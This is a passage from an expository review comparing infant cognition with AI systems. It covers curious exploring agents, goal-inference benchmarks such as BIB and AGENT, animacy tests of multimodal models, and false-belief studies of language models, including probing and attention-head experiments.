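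Some AI agents experiment without being asked to. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes Eko, an agent that explores a simulated island. After Eko climbed onto a ledge that had seemed too high, it removed one supporting block and tried again, to find out how high it could climb. This is a controlled comparison much like those children make in play. But Eko sometimes accepted appealing explanations too quickly.

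### Learners that choose their own experience

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, built an early example of a network that learned by acting. Their agent could move around a simulated room and push nearby objects. It consisted of two networks. A world-model looked at the views before and after an action and worked out what the action had been. A self-model predicted how large the world-model's error would be for each possible action. The agent then favoured actions with large predicted errors:

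probability of an action ∝ exp(β × predicted error)

where β sets how strongly it prefers them. Nobody rewarded it for approaching objects.

At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and its prediction error fell as it learned the effects of its own movements. Then the error rose, because the agent had started seeking out objects, whose movements were harder to predict. It came to interact with objects in about 60% of frames, compared with under 1% for an agent that acted at random. In rooms with two objects, an agent that predicted its errors 40 steps ahead later brought the objects together and played with both, but an agent that predicted only five steps ahead did not.

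The curious agent also learned more. A readout of its network identified which of 16 shapes was in view 28.5% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the random agent. The order of its stages is weaker evidence that it resembles infants, because the agent's own movement was both the easiest thing to predict and the most common.

Seeking out prediction errors is also a crude way to experiment. An agent that does this can get stuck on anything it can never predict, such as static on a screen. It looks for surprises, whereas a person testing a blicket machine looks for results that would rule out an explanation.

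Newer robot models are better at predicting interventions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version called V-JEPA 2-AC, which keeps the video-trained encoder fixed and adds a predictor that also receives the robot's action. To carry out a task, the robot gets a picture of the goal and searches for the actions a that minimise

d(P(E(current view), a), E(goal picture))

where E is the encoder, P is the new predictor and d is a measure of distance. It performs the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

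According to *World Models* (2026), a survey, the encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video and the predictor from less than 62 hours of robot video. This was enough for the system to control real robot arms without training on the particular tasks. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the same division but trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of robot recordings.

Most of the training data came from watching, and a little experience of acting made it usable. This is limited evidence of causal understanding. Models of this kind responded to the action in the tests with wrong actions, but a change of colour could also raise their error. They also choose actions to reach a goal, not to find out how something works.

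### What reaching changes for infants

Infants' own actions can change how they interpret other people's. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds, who can barely grasp anything, mittens that stuck to toys, so they could pick up a toy by swiping at it. After a few minutes with the mittens, the infants took Woodward's reaching test and looked longer when the person switched to the other toy. Infants who took the test before using the mittens did not look longer at the switch.

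Infants wearing the mittens also see a hand moving toys, so the effect might have come from watching. Sarah Gerson and Woodward tested this in 2014 by comparing infants who used the mittens with infants who only watched someone else use them. Only the infants who used the mittens showed the effect. But it did not carry over to a new setting, so a few minutes of action does not seem to produce a general concept of a goal.

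Infants can also learn something about actions before they can reach. In 2019, Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Elizabeth Spelke tested 152 three-month-olds who had no mitten training. When a person's touch made an object change, the infants looked longer if the person had taken a needlessly long path to it. This difference disappeared when a short gap in space and time separated the hand from the change. The infants seemed sensitive to both cause and effort without having grasped objects themselves. These studies suggest that acting speeds up some of this learning but is not always necessary.

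### The case for joining observation and action

Dupoux and colleagues argue that AI systems need to combine learning from observation (System A) with learning from action (System B), as children do. System A can learn from huge amounts of data, but it can't select what data to get next and has trouble separating correlation from causation. System B can test what its actions do, but it needs a great many attempts and a clear goal.

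System A and System B could each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a compact description of the scene, predictions for planning, and prediction errors that serve as a reward for curiosity. System B can give System A more useful data by turning the camera, moving an object or repeating an event. A third component, System M, would control when the model watches, acts, plans or replays memories. Engineers now make most of these choices when they design a model's training.

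System M's rules would come from a process like evolution and stay fixed during the AI system's lifetime. Each simulated lifetime would count as one trial, and the process could take millions of them. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learning of this breadth is probably decades away.

The hidden-motor example supports their central point, because it shows that some causal questions can't be answered from passive data. The finding that adults learned less from watching tests than from choosing them also supports it. But observation can teach more about causes than their general claim suggests. Video often shows other people intervening, and Lampinen and colleagues' network learned to experiment from recordings alone. The Zero-shot World Model, trained only on video, can predict how a scene would change if one patch moved.

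Language models complicate the argument further. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn essentially nothing once deployed. But a language model that works out how a new blicket machine operates has learned something, even though its weights stay the same and the knowledge disappears when the conversation ends. Language models also don't learn only by observing, since their developers usually add reinforcement learning, a form of learning from action, after training on text.

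The evidence therefore favours combining watching and acting, but it doesn't show that a system needs to do both from the start or control the mixture itself. V-JEPA 2-AC learned first by watching and then from recorded actions, in an order that engineers chose. Dupoux and colleagues warn that giving a system more freedom over how it explores and learns makes it harder to guarantee that it keeps to its intended objectives.

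## Tests of goals and preferences given to infants and models

A person crossing a room, unlike a rolling ball, is moving toward a goal. To predict where the person will go, an observer needs some idea of that goal, the obstacles, and how much effort the goal is worth to the person. Woodward's reaching experiment and Gergely's jumping-circle experiment each tested one expectation about goal-directed movement, but their displays differed so much that the results are hard to compare. Neither display can supply the thousands of examples that a neural network needs for training.

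### Six tasks in a grid world

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) designed the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, a set of tests, to solve both problems. Its videos show a grid from above, where a simple shape without eyes or limbs (the agent) moves among other shapes and black barriers. A program generates the videos, so researchers can make as many as they need.

Each episode begins with eight familiarisation videos that show how the agent behaves. A test video follows, with one of two endings. The unexpected ending doesn't fit the agent's goal, but it usually looks more like the familiarisation videos than the expected ending, which does fit. An observer who reacts only to changes in appearance should therefore find the expected ending more surprising.

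| Task | Familiarisation | Expected ending | Unexpected ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | The agent goes to the same one of two objects, in about the same place | The objects have swapped places, and the agent goes to its usual object | The agent goes to the usual place, where the other object now is |
| Multi-agent | The agent goes to the same object wherever it is | A new agent goes to the other object | The original agent goes to the other object |
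| Inaccessible goal | As above | Barriers enclose the usual object, and the agent goes to the other one | The agent goes to the other object although it could reach both |
| Efficient agent | The agent takes a short path round a barrier | The barrier has gone or changed, and the agent takes the new short path | The agent takes the old path, which is now needlessly long |
| Inefficient agent | The agent takes the same curved path with no barrier in its way | The agent takes a short path | The agent still takes a long path |
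| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key to remove a barrier, then goes to an object | The barrier no longer blocks the object, and the agent goes straight there | The agent fetches the key anyway |

### How infants did

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) gave these tasks to 58 infants aged 11 months. They had registered the experiment's design and analysis in advance. The infants watched at home over Zoom and completed 288 sessions in total, with 47 to 49 infants per task. In the results below, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if infants had no real tendency to look longer at either ending.

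| Task | Infants' looking | p |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Longer at the unexpected ending | .049 |
| Multi-agent | No reliable difference | .071 |
| Inaccessible goal | No reliable difference | .891 |
| Efficient agent | Longer at the unexpected ending | .008 |
| Inefficient agent | No reliable difference | .119 |
| Instrumental action | No reliable difference | .853 |

The evidence that infants expect agents to act efficiently is fairly strong. The goal-directed result would be weak by itself, because six tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁶). However, the team had found the same effect in an earlier experiment with 24 infants, and the result agrees with Woodward's finding. The two successes also extend the earlier results to faceless shapes seen from above, a view infants rarely have of anyone.

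The multi-agent task tests whether an observer connects a preference to a particular agent. Infants did not appear to make this connection either, and they looked slightly longer at the *expected* ending. Stojnić and colleagues think the new agent may have attracted attention because it appeared only in that ending. In a 2007 experiment that did find agent-specific expectations in infants, the new person appeared in both endings.

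The team also has explanations for the other failures. When the barriers changed, infants may have thought the agent was in a different place, where its old goal no longer applied. The key was a tool they had never handled, and infants understand a new tool better after using it. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. Another possibility is that 11-month-olds do not have these expectations about moving shapes.

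The team is less convincing when it concludes that infants expect even an agent with a history of detours to act efficiently. It bases this mainly on finding no reliable difference between the results for the efficient and inefficient agents, but failing to find a difference between two tasks is not good evidence that the effect is present in both.

### What the neural networks learned

Stojnić and colleagues tested three neural networks on the same videos, after the networks had trained on thousands of background episodes with expected endings. In some episodes, the agent crossed the grid to reach a single object. In others, two objects lay right beside the agent and it always chose the same one. To pass the goal-directed task, a network had to combine what it had learned about preferences and about movement.

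All three networks summarised the familiarisation videos as a list of numbers that described the agent. Two used this summary to predict the agent's next movement, and one used it to predict the next frame of the video. The surprise score was the largest prediction error in any frame.

The networks responded to inefficient paths even more strongly than infants did, but they failed the goal-directed task. One movement predictor expected the agent to return to the old place, and the other two networks had no clear expectation. Gandhi and colleagues had noticed that these two predicted a move to the closer object in about 70% of trials. A network that always predicts a short path to the nearest object can score very well on efficiency tests without representing what the agent wants.

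To compare the networks with infants, the team put their reactions on a common scale and calculated

error = √(average over tasks of (model's reaction − infants' reaction)²)

where the reaction is the response to the unexpected ending. The networks' errors ranged from 0.297 to 0.492. A constant score of zero, which amounts to never being surprised, had an error of only 0.143, so it matched the infants better than any of the networks did.

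This comparison is harsher on the networks than it seems. The infants' reactions were all close to zero, so even a model that reacted strongly and correctly to all six tasks could have had a large error. The failure on the goal-directed task is better evidence that the networks differ from infants.

### Inferring goals from costs and rewards

Inverse planning is one account of how observers work out goals. A planner starts with a goal and looks for a cheap way to reach it. An observer does the reverse, by asking which goal would make the observed actions a sensible choice. The account assumes that agents weigh reward against cost and sometimes make mistakes:

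P(choice | preferences) = exp(β(R − C)) / sum of exp(β(R − C)) over all options

R is the reward from an option, C is its cost, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best option. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. Bayes' rule then gives the observer's conclusion:

P(preferences | choice) ∝ P(choice | preferences) × P(preferences)

Suppose an agent can go to a ball or a cup, each two steps away. Each step lowers the agent's utility by 1, and β is 0.5. Reaching the object it prefers adds 6, and reaching the other adds 4. At first, the observer considers both preferences equally likely.

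If the agent prefers the ball, R − C is 4 for the ball and 2 for the cup, so it goes to the ball with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. If it prefers the cup, the probability is 27%. An observer who sees it go to the ball should therefore be 73% confident that it prefers the ball. Now suppose a wall makes the path to the ball six steps long:

| Scene | Agent goes to | Probability if it prefers the ball | Probability if it prefers the cup | Observer's confidence that it prefers the ball |
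|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | Ball | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Wall in front of the ball | Ball | 27% | 5% | 85% |
| Wall in front of the ball | Cup | 73% | 95% | 43% |

If an agent walks a long way round a wall to reach a ball when a cup is within easy reach, that is stronger evidence that it prefers the ball than if the path to the ball had been easy. Choosing the cup would reveal little about its preference, because even an agent that prefers the ball will usually avoid such a long detour. In Liu's experiment, ten-month-olds similarly inferred which target a character valued more from the effort it made to reach each one.

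The same rule produces the expectation that agents will act efficiently. If someone removes the wall and the agent is still heading for the ball, the direct path takes 2 units of effort and the old one takes 6. The reward is the same for both, so the agent should take the old path only about 12% of the time. An observer who uses the rule to reason backward from actions would be surprised to see the agent take it. One set of assumptions therefore covers goals, effort and preferences, whereas the networks had learned about short paths but not about preferences.

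### Models with these assumptions built in

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a version of this account for the benchmark. They gave the model a great deal of structure:

- Each agent has its own lasting preferences among objects and its own level of efficiency.
- A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2.
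- Agents know which objects they can't reach and choose among the rest.
- A key opens a lock.

The model also received the positions of everything in the grid, so it didn't have to find objects in a video. In this version, preferences alone determine the goal, and effort affects only the path.

The model still had to learn about each agent from the eight familiarisation videos. A standard unbiased starting assumption counts as one imaginary choice of each of two objects. After the agent chooses the same object eight times, the probability that it will choose that object again is therefore (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%. For a new agent, the probability is 50%. The model counts an ending as surprising if its estimate of the agent's goal or efficiency changes sharply, or if it can't explain the movement.

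The table shows how often each model gave the unexpected ending the higher surprise score, across all the benchmark's episodes. In the inefficient-agent test, a model was correct if it gave a long path a lower surprise score when the inefficient agent took it than when an efficient agent did.

| Task | Frame predictor | Movement predictor, frame order used | Movement predictor, frame order ignored | Bayesian model |
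|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 47.6% | 48.3% | 26.3% | 99.7% |
| Multi-agent | 50.3% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0% | 81.6% | 76.9% | 99.7% |
| Efficient agent (old path) | 99.2% | 92.8% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Inefficient agent | 50.1% | 56.5% | 73.8% | 96.6% |
| Instrumental action | 79.9% | 77.9% | 67.0% | 98.5% |

The Bayesian model's near-perfect scores do not make it a good model of 11-month-olds, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe its inferences as human-like. The benchmark's correct answers came from earlier infant studies, but infants who later took the benchmark showed reliable effects on only two tasks. The model's scores show that its built-in assumptions are enough to solve the benchmark, but not that infants use them or that a network couldn't learn them.

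*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison with three-dimensional animations. Besides goals and efficiency, it tested whether a model could infer a hidden obstacle from a detour, and a preference from the effort an agent was willing to make. A network could learn the simple shortcut that agents jump whenever there is a wall, so in some videos the wall had a doorway that made jumping unnecessary. A neural network did fairly well on videos like those in its training set but had great difficulty with new physical situations. A model with built-in planning and physics generalised better.

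These early comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. The neural networks in both benchmarks were small and learned about agents from a narrow set of animations, so their failures are weak evidence of what a large model could learn from natural video.

### Teaching a network about animacy first

In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) gave a network one early concept, the difference between animate and inanimate things, and measured how much it helped. This approach falls between building in a full theory of agents and having the network learn everything together.

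In one study, two neural networks received picture sequences based on Woodward's experiment. An actor went to one of two objects, the objects swapped places, and the network predicted where the actor would go next. Animate actors, such as a girl or a dog, always went to the same object again, while inanimate ones, such as a suitcase, always returned to the same place. One network received the label "animate" or "non-animate" with each actor, but not what the label meant. The other had to learn the difference from the actors' behaviour.

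With 320 training examples, the network with labels reached perfect accuracy, while the one without labels reached about 80%. With four times as many examples, the network without labels still reached only 87%. On a version with new actors, the network with labels was again perfect, while the other reached 65%.

The labels made the task much easier because they completely determined the right answer in this artificial world. Treger and Ullman partly dealt with this problem in another experiment, where both networks saw whether the actor could move by itself. One network learned to classify actors from this movement using 320 examples, then learned the prediction task from another 640, and performed almost perfectly. The other network learned everything together and reached only 74% with 1,280 examples.

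This is good evidence that learning a useful distinction first can save a lot of data. But the researchers chose the distinction and supplied its labels. An infant or a self-supervised model would have to discover that, of the many differences between things, self-propelled movement is one that matters.

### Recent tests of multimodal and video models

Few studies have tested large self-supervised video models on goals, efficiency or helping. Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on benchmarks that cover physical events. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) presents further tasks and a self-supervised model to go with them. According to Treger and Ullman, that work showed that current networks are limited in attributing goals.

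In a revised version of their paper, Treger and Ullman gave eight multimodal models a test like Woodward's. In each video, an actor went to one of two objects once, and then the objects swapped places. The model chose which of two pictures was more likely to come next. Inanimate actors moved only because a pendulum pushed them. Treger and Ullman also tested 200 adults, who watched one video each.

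The first two columns of the table give the percentage of answers that Treger and Ullman counted as correct. The correct answer was that an animate actor would follow the object and an inanimate one would repeat its path. The last column gives the percentage of animate actors that the model predicted would follow the object, minus the percentage for inanimate actors. A model that treated both kinds of actor alike would score about zero in this column.

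| Model or group | Animate | Inanimate | Difference in following the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 73 points |
| People | 75% | 81% | 56 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 53 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 42 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 31 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 points |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | −3 points |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | −5 points |
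| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | −12 points |

All eight models could tell animate actors from inanimate ones, with an average accuracy of 98%, but Treger and Ullman conclude that most of them failed to use this knowledge to predict what the actor would do. That seems right for the bottom four, but the last column suggests a different reading of Claude Opus 4.6. It expected most actors to repeat their path, but it was far more likely to expect a girl or a dog not to than a ball. In each family, only the stronger model made different predictions for animate and inanimate actors.

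The test has some weaknesses. After seeing a girl approach a cake once, an observer can't be sure that she wants the cake, and a quarter of the adults gave the "wrong" answer. The inanimate videos also showed a pendulum, so a model could have reacted to the pendulum instead of the type of actor. All eight models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a test with more natural material, based on 3,477 recordings from 348 people wearing recording devices. Multimodal models had to infer each person's goal, and they suggested a relevant one only 55% of the time. A person's goal in such recordings may depend on their plans and habits as well as on what is visible.

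Video generators provide a different kind of evidence because they have to produce an agent's behaviour. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives these models the opening of a situation without saying how it should end. In one prompt, a woman repeatedly fails to reach a pen under a table while a boy watches from nearby. A model that has learned how people respond to such situations should show the boy helping.

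| Task | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 | Hailuo 02 | Kling 2.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching around an obstacle | 68.6% | 62.9% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| Helping someone reach a goal | 62.2% | 48.9% | 68.9% | 55.6% |
| Helping based on what the other person can see | 84.4% | 53.3% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

These percentages come from five yes-or-no questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about each video, including whether it followed the prompt and looked realistic. A video could therefore score 60% without showing the intended behaviour or a sensible social response, so the percentages are not the share of videos in which someone helped. People who judged a sample of the videos were stricter than Gemini about the behaviour and the social response. The benchmark has only nine prompts per task, so the ranking of the models on any one task is uncertain.

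### A concept of agency or a set of motion cues

An infant or model could pass these tests by using a concept of an agent, something that chooses actions to reach its goals. It could also pass by using separate cues, such as "things that start moving by themselves tend to go back to the same object" or "moving shapes take short paths".

Infants use motion cues to identify agents. In an experiment by Luo and Baillargeon (2005), five-month-olds saw a box start moving by itself. They then expected it to go to the same object as before, as they would expect of a person in Woodward's test. This expectation about the box's goal went beyond the movement that had identified it as an agent. Infants may therefore know more about agents than the cues they use to identify them, just as someone who recognises a dog by its bark can know a great deal more about dogs.

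Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two explanations directly, though with adults, in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. They made animations of two shapes that could help, ignore or obstruct each other while moving objects to the corners of a scene. The adults identified the right goal from 36 possibilities 78% of the time and correctly judged whether the shapes were friendly, neutral or hostile 89% of the time.

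The researchers built a model called SIMPLE, which infers goals by simulating the scene. It guesses the shapes' goals, relationship and strength, calculates how they would then move, and compares the result with the video:

P(observed movement | guess) ∝ exp(−β × total distance between simulated and observed positions)

It then revises the guess, focusing on a part of the video where the two differ. For comparison, the team trained a network to classify goals and relationships from the shapes' positions, movement and contacts, without simulation.

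The most informative scenes were tugs-of-war, in which both shapes held the same object and pulled it towards different corners. The shapes often moved together, much as they would if they were carrying it as a team. The network identified none of these relationships correctly and often mistook competition for cooperation. SIMPLE identified 91% of the relationships correctly. It identified only 59% of the individual goals, compared with 76% for people. Ying and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro also did poorly on these scenes.

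This is evidence that people do more than match patterns of movement, but it probably overstates how closely SIMPLE resembles them. SIMPLE appears to use the same kind of simulator that generated the videos, an advantage people didn't have. It also needs many simulations to interpret one scene, while people often understand such scenes at a glance. Ying and colleagues accept that people may use simple cues when a scene is easy.

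The best way to distinguish a concept of agency from a set of cues is to keep a movement the same and change whether it makes sense. For example, jumping over a wall is efficient if the wall is solid but wasteful if it has a doorway. In Gergely's study, infants passed a test of this kind by looking longer at a familiar jump only when the barrier that had justified it was gone. In Liu's study, ten-month-olds went further and used the effort behind an action to predict a later choice. These results suggest that infants have a concept of agency, even if incomplete, by the end of their first year. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark alone would be weaker evidence, because infants passed only two of its tasks and the networks passed one of those two without representing goals.

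The question is open for self-supervised video models. Researchers could show V-JEPA 2 the same jump with and without a doorway and measure its prediction error in each case. A model that passed this test might still not use reverse planning, the method SIMPLE uses. Ying and colleagues suggest training a fast network to reproduce the conclusions of a slow simulation. Such a network would infer goals directly from movement, as a cue-based system does. It could still have a concept of agency in the sense used here if its conclusions changed correctly with new obstacles and carried over to new kinds of agent.

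## Models that learn mainly from language

Infants watch people reach for toys for months before they learn the word "want". A language model starts with text, which often describes people wanting, believing and forgetting things. If it is trained only on text, it never receives an image of a person or a toy. Developers of multimodal models have usually added vision later, by training an existing language model to accept the output of an image encoder. Such a model may be able to define object permanence before it has processed any images.

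If later reasoning depends on early concepts of objects and agents, a model that learns from language before it forms those concepts might do well on hard questions and still fail easy ones.

### Early and late abilities in multimodal models

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested this with CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions about pictures and videos. The questions cover 12 abilities, which the team assigned to the stages of childhood that Piaget proposed. To test permanence, for example, a video shows someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling them, and the model has to choose where the ball is. The team ran 230 models with 11 different prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for two of the strongest models:

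| Piaget's stage | Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infancy | Telling where one object ends and another begins | 86 | 87 | 79 |
| Infancy | Continuity | 79 | 63 | 64 |
| Infancy | Permanence | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Infancy | Spatial layout | 76 | 68 | 61 |
| Infancy | Constant size and shape | 91 | 81 | 88 |
| School age | Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| School age | Seeing what others see | 92 | 43 | 55 |
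| School age | Conservation of quantity | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| School age | Classes and subclasses | 72 | 58 | 75 |
| Adolescence | Seeing what others want | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Adolescence | Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 78 | 85 |
| Adolescence | Tool use | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Models did best on the abilities in the last group, which also improved the most with model size. Seven of the nine earlier abilities improved significantly less. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at working out what another person can see. Models trained to reason step by step did no better than their ordinary counterparts on most abilities.

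To compare questions with different numbers of answer options, the team divided accuracy by the accuracy expected from guessing. This favours abilities tested with more options, because a perfect score is 2 on true-or-false questions but 4 on questions with four options. The unadjusted scores show a similar trend, so the main finding does not depend on this correction.

A bigger problem is how the benchmark assigns abilities to stages. It places "seeing what others want" in adolescence, but Woodward's six-month-olds already treated a reach as directed at a particular toy. It places intuitive physics at school age, although infants of two and a half months expect one solid object to stop another. Li and colleagues also deliberately made the questions much harder than infant tests, and adults got about a quarter of the spatial layout questions wrong. The results therefore don't show that models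 have the abilities of teenagers but lack those of babies.

What people write about may explain the pattern better than age does. Text often describes what tools are for and what people are trying to do, but rarely which cup hides a ball after a shuffle or how a table looks from the other side.

The published scores also vary more than the overall conclusion suggests. Seven of the 30 models listed individually reverse the usual pattern, scoring higher on recognizing what others see than on recognizing what others want. QVQ-72B, for example, scored 83% on the first and 31% on the second. These models may really be different, but reversals this large could also come from a mix-up in the table's columns.

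The models sometimes failed to apply knowledge they had. Adding a short description of the concept being tested to the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6%, while most other prompts did not help.

### Concept hacking

A model can answer a question correctly because it has seen many like it. To check for this, Li and colleagues changed the pictures in 45 of their questions so that the opposite answer became correct, a method they call concept hacking.

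In one original picture, a bridge runs out to sea and looks narrower in the distance. The model is asked whether the bridge really gets narrower, and the correct answer is no. The altered picture has the same view and question, but the bridge does taper. A model that understands how distance affects apparent size should get both right, while one that has only learned to answer "no" to questions about bridges and distance will get only the first right. GPT-4o got the second wrong, explaining that the narrowing was an illusion.

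Most models scored above chance on both versions, but below people. People did equally well on both, but almost no model did. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the original pictures but worse than chance on the altered ones, which suggests they used a shortcut. Others showed the reverse, probably because they took the narrowing at face value in both. Larger models were not reliably better.

This is good evidence that a high score on the ordinary questions can overstate what a model understands. It is weaker evidence about any particular concept, because the 45 pairs cover 12 abilities, with about four pairs for each.

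All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and their scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. Later models have improved on at least one related test. In Treger and Ullman's version of the reaching experiment, GPT-4o treated animate and inanimate actors much alike, while GPT-5.2 clearly distinguished them. But strong newer models could still fail simple visual questions. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) consists of 235 questions that are easy for people, including counting and spatial problems. Graduate students proposed them in October 2025 because leading chatbots got them wrong. The students were looking for failures, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common such questions are.

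### The order in which children come to understand minds

Children's understanding of minds develops in a fairly regular order. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, describes five steps found in studies of hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe:

1. Two people can want different things.
2. Two people can believe different things about the same situation.
3. A person can be ignorant of something.
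4. A person can believe something false.
5. A person can feel one emotion and show another.

In China, Japan and Singapore, children take the second and third steps in the opposite order. Wellman connects this with conversation, since Chinese parents talk more about knowing and American parents more about thinking.

The best-known test concerns the fourth step. In one version, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. Children are then asked where David will look when he comes back. Younger children consistently choose the fridge, where the wine is, and older ones choose the garage. In the first such experiment, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, no child aged three to four answered correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

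*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) offers one account of what changes by modeling an adult's understanding of minds as a small programming language. Removing one rule leaves a language that can represent agents but not their false beliefs, which may be closer to a three-year-old's understanding.

Researchers have mostly tested language models on false belief and largely skipped the earlier steps, so it is hard to say whether the models follow the children's order. One comparison goes against it, because many larger language models do better on stories about false beliefs than on stories about true ones, whereas young children find the true-belief stories easier.

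### Scores and small changes of wording

Michal Kosinski (2024) gave language models 40 newly written false-belief tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models now match people on many such tests, and Dhole (2026), in *BabyReasoningBench*, considers most classic developmental tasks trivial for them in written form. The standard stories are therefore nearly useless for comparing the best models, and because they are so well known, high scores on them are hard to interpret.

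Altered stories are more informative. In one classic task, a character who cannot see inside a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" should expect chocolate. Tomer Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still often answered as if the character expected chocolate. But this error could come from a weak grasp of transparency rather than of belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag.

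In 2025, Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to search for stories that models would get wrong, by varying who enters, leaves, speaks and moves things. GPT-4o answered 9% of these correctly and Llama-3.1-70B none. A model that reliably understood beliefs should not have failed on so many, even though a search for failures naturally produces low scores and adults sometimes fail on altered stories too.

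Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models on 192 short stories like the one about the wine. David either sees Marta move the wine or misses it, and each story stops just before the name of a place. The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two places:

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

The value should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it. The stories also vary the order of the places, so a model can't succeed by always choosing, say, the most recent one.

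For 14 of the 41 models, answers depended reliably on what David had seen. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, although the largest models were not the most accurate.

The last sentence of the story can mention David's belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") or only his action ("David goes to get the wine from the"). Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found that this small change had a large effect in 17 open models. The table shows their results for four sizes of OLMo 2 after its main training on text, with averages calculated from them:

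| Parameters | "Thinks": false belief | "Thinks": true belief | Average | Action: false belief | Action: true belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 75% | 52% | 25% | 77% | 51% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 69% | 63% | 4% | 100% | 52% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 19% | 56% | 54% | 90% | 72% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 35% | 67% | 83% | 75% | 79% |

The 13-billion-parameter model nearly always chose the garage when the text used the word "thinks", whether or not David had watched Marta move the wine. Testing it only on false beliefs would have made its understanding look nearly perfect, just as the ordinary bridge picture made GPT-4o look competent.

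The largest model did much better when the sentence described an action. Its average of 79% means that it used what David had seen to predict where he would go. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the OLMo 2 training data and did not find these stories, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. It could still have learned the general plot from similar stories.

People are also more likely to choose the old place after "thinks". A speaker who was sure that David was right would more naturally say "knows", so "thinks" suggests that he may be wrong. Trott and colleagues found that this effect was about as large in people as in a typical model, but the effect of what David had seen was larger in people than in any of the 41 models. So patterns in text could explain all of people's response to the verb, but only part of their response to what a character knows.

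Training models to follow instructions somewhat weakened the effect of "thinks", while training them to reason strengthened it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) takes a more favourable view of reasoning. The difference may arise because Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next words directly, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning first.

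Models trained on as much language as a child hears show much less ability on false-belief tasks. Dhole tested two small models trained on 10 million and 100 million words of text chosen to resemble children's language experience. On one false-belief task, both answered seven of 11 questions correctly. If each question had two options, random guessing would get at least seven right more than a quarter of the time. On another false-belief task, the models answered four and seven of 11 correctly.

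### Beliefs inside the models

In 2024 Zhu and colleagues looked for representations of characters' beliefs in two small language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, linear probes on the attention heads could decode both what the main character believed and what was true. The representation of the facts was fairly stable, but the representation of the character's belief changed with the wording of the prompt, even when the new wording should have made no difference.

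Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, went beyond probes and tested whether models use such information. They ran Qwen2.5-14B on a story in which a character misses the move and saved the output of one attention head. Next, they ran it on a matching story in which the character sees the move, replaced that head's output with the saved one, and measured

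effect of the head = margin after the swap − margin before it

The margin is the model's score for the answer that the swap should produce minus its score for the original answer. Repeating the measurement for all 1,920 heads showed which ones mattered.

Sahin and colleagues found two largely separate groups of attention heads. Heads in layers 29 to 35 registered whether the character's belief still matched the world, and heads in later layers retrieved the name of the place. When the researchers altered the signal from the first group, the later heads switched their attention from one place to the other, so the signal works like a pointer to the answer. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) gives a similar account, in which beliefs and facts share one slot and the model separates them by how it routes information through that slot.

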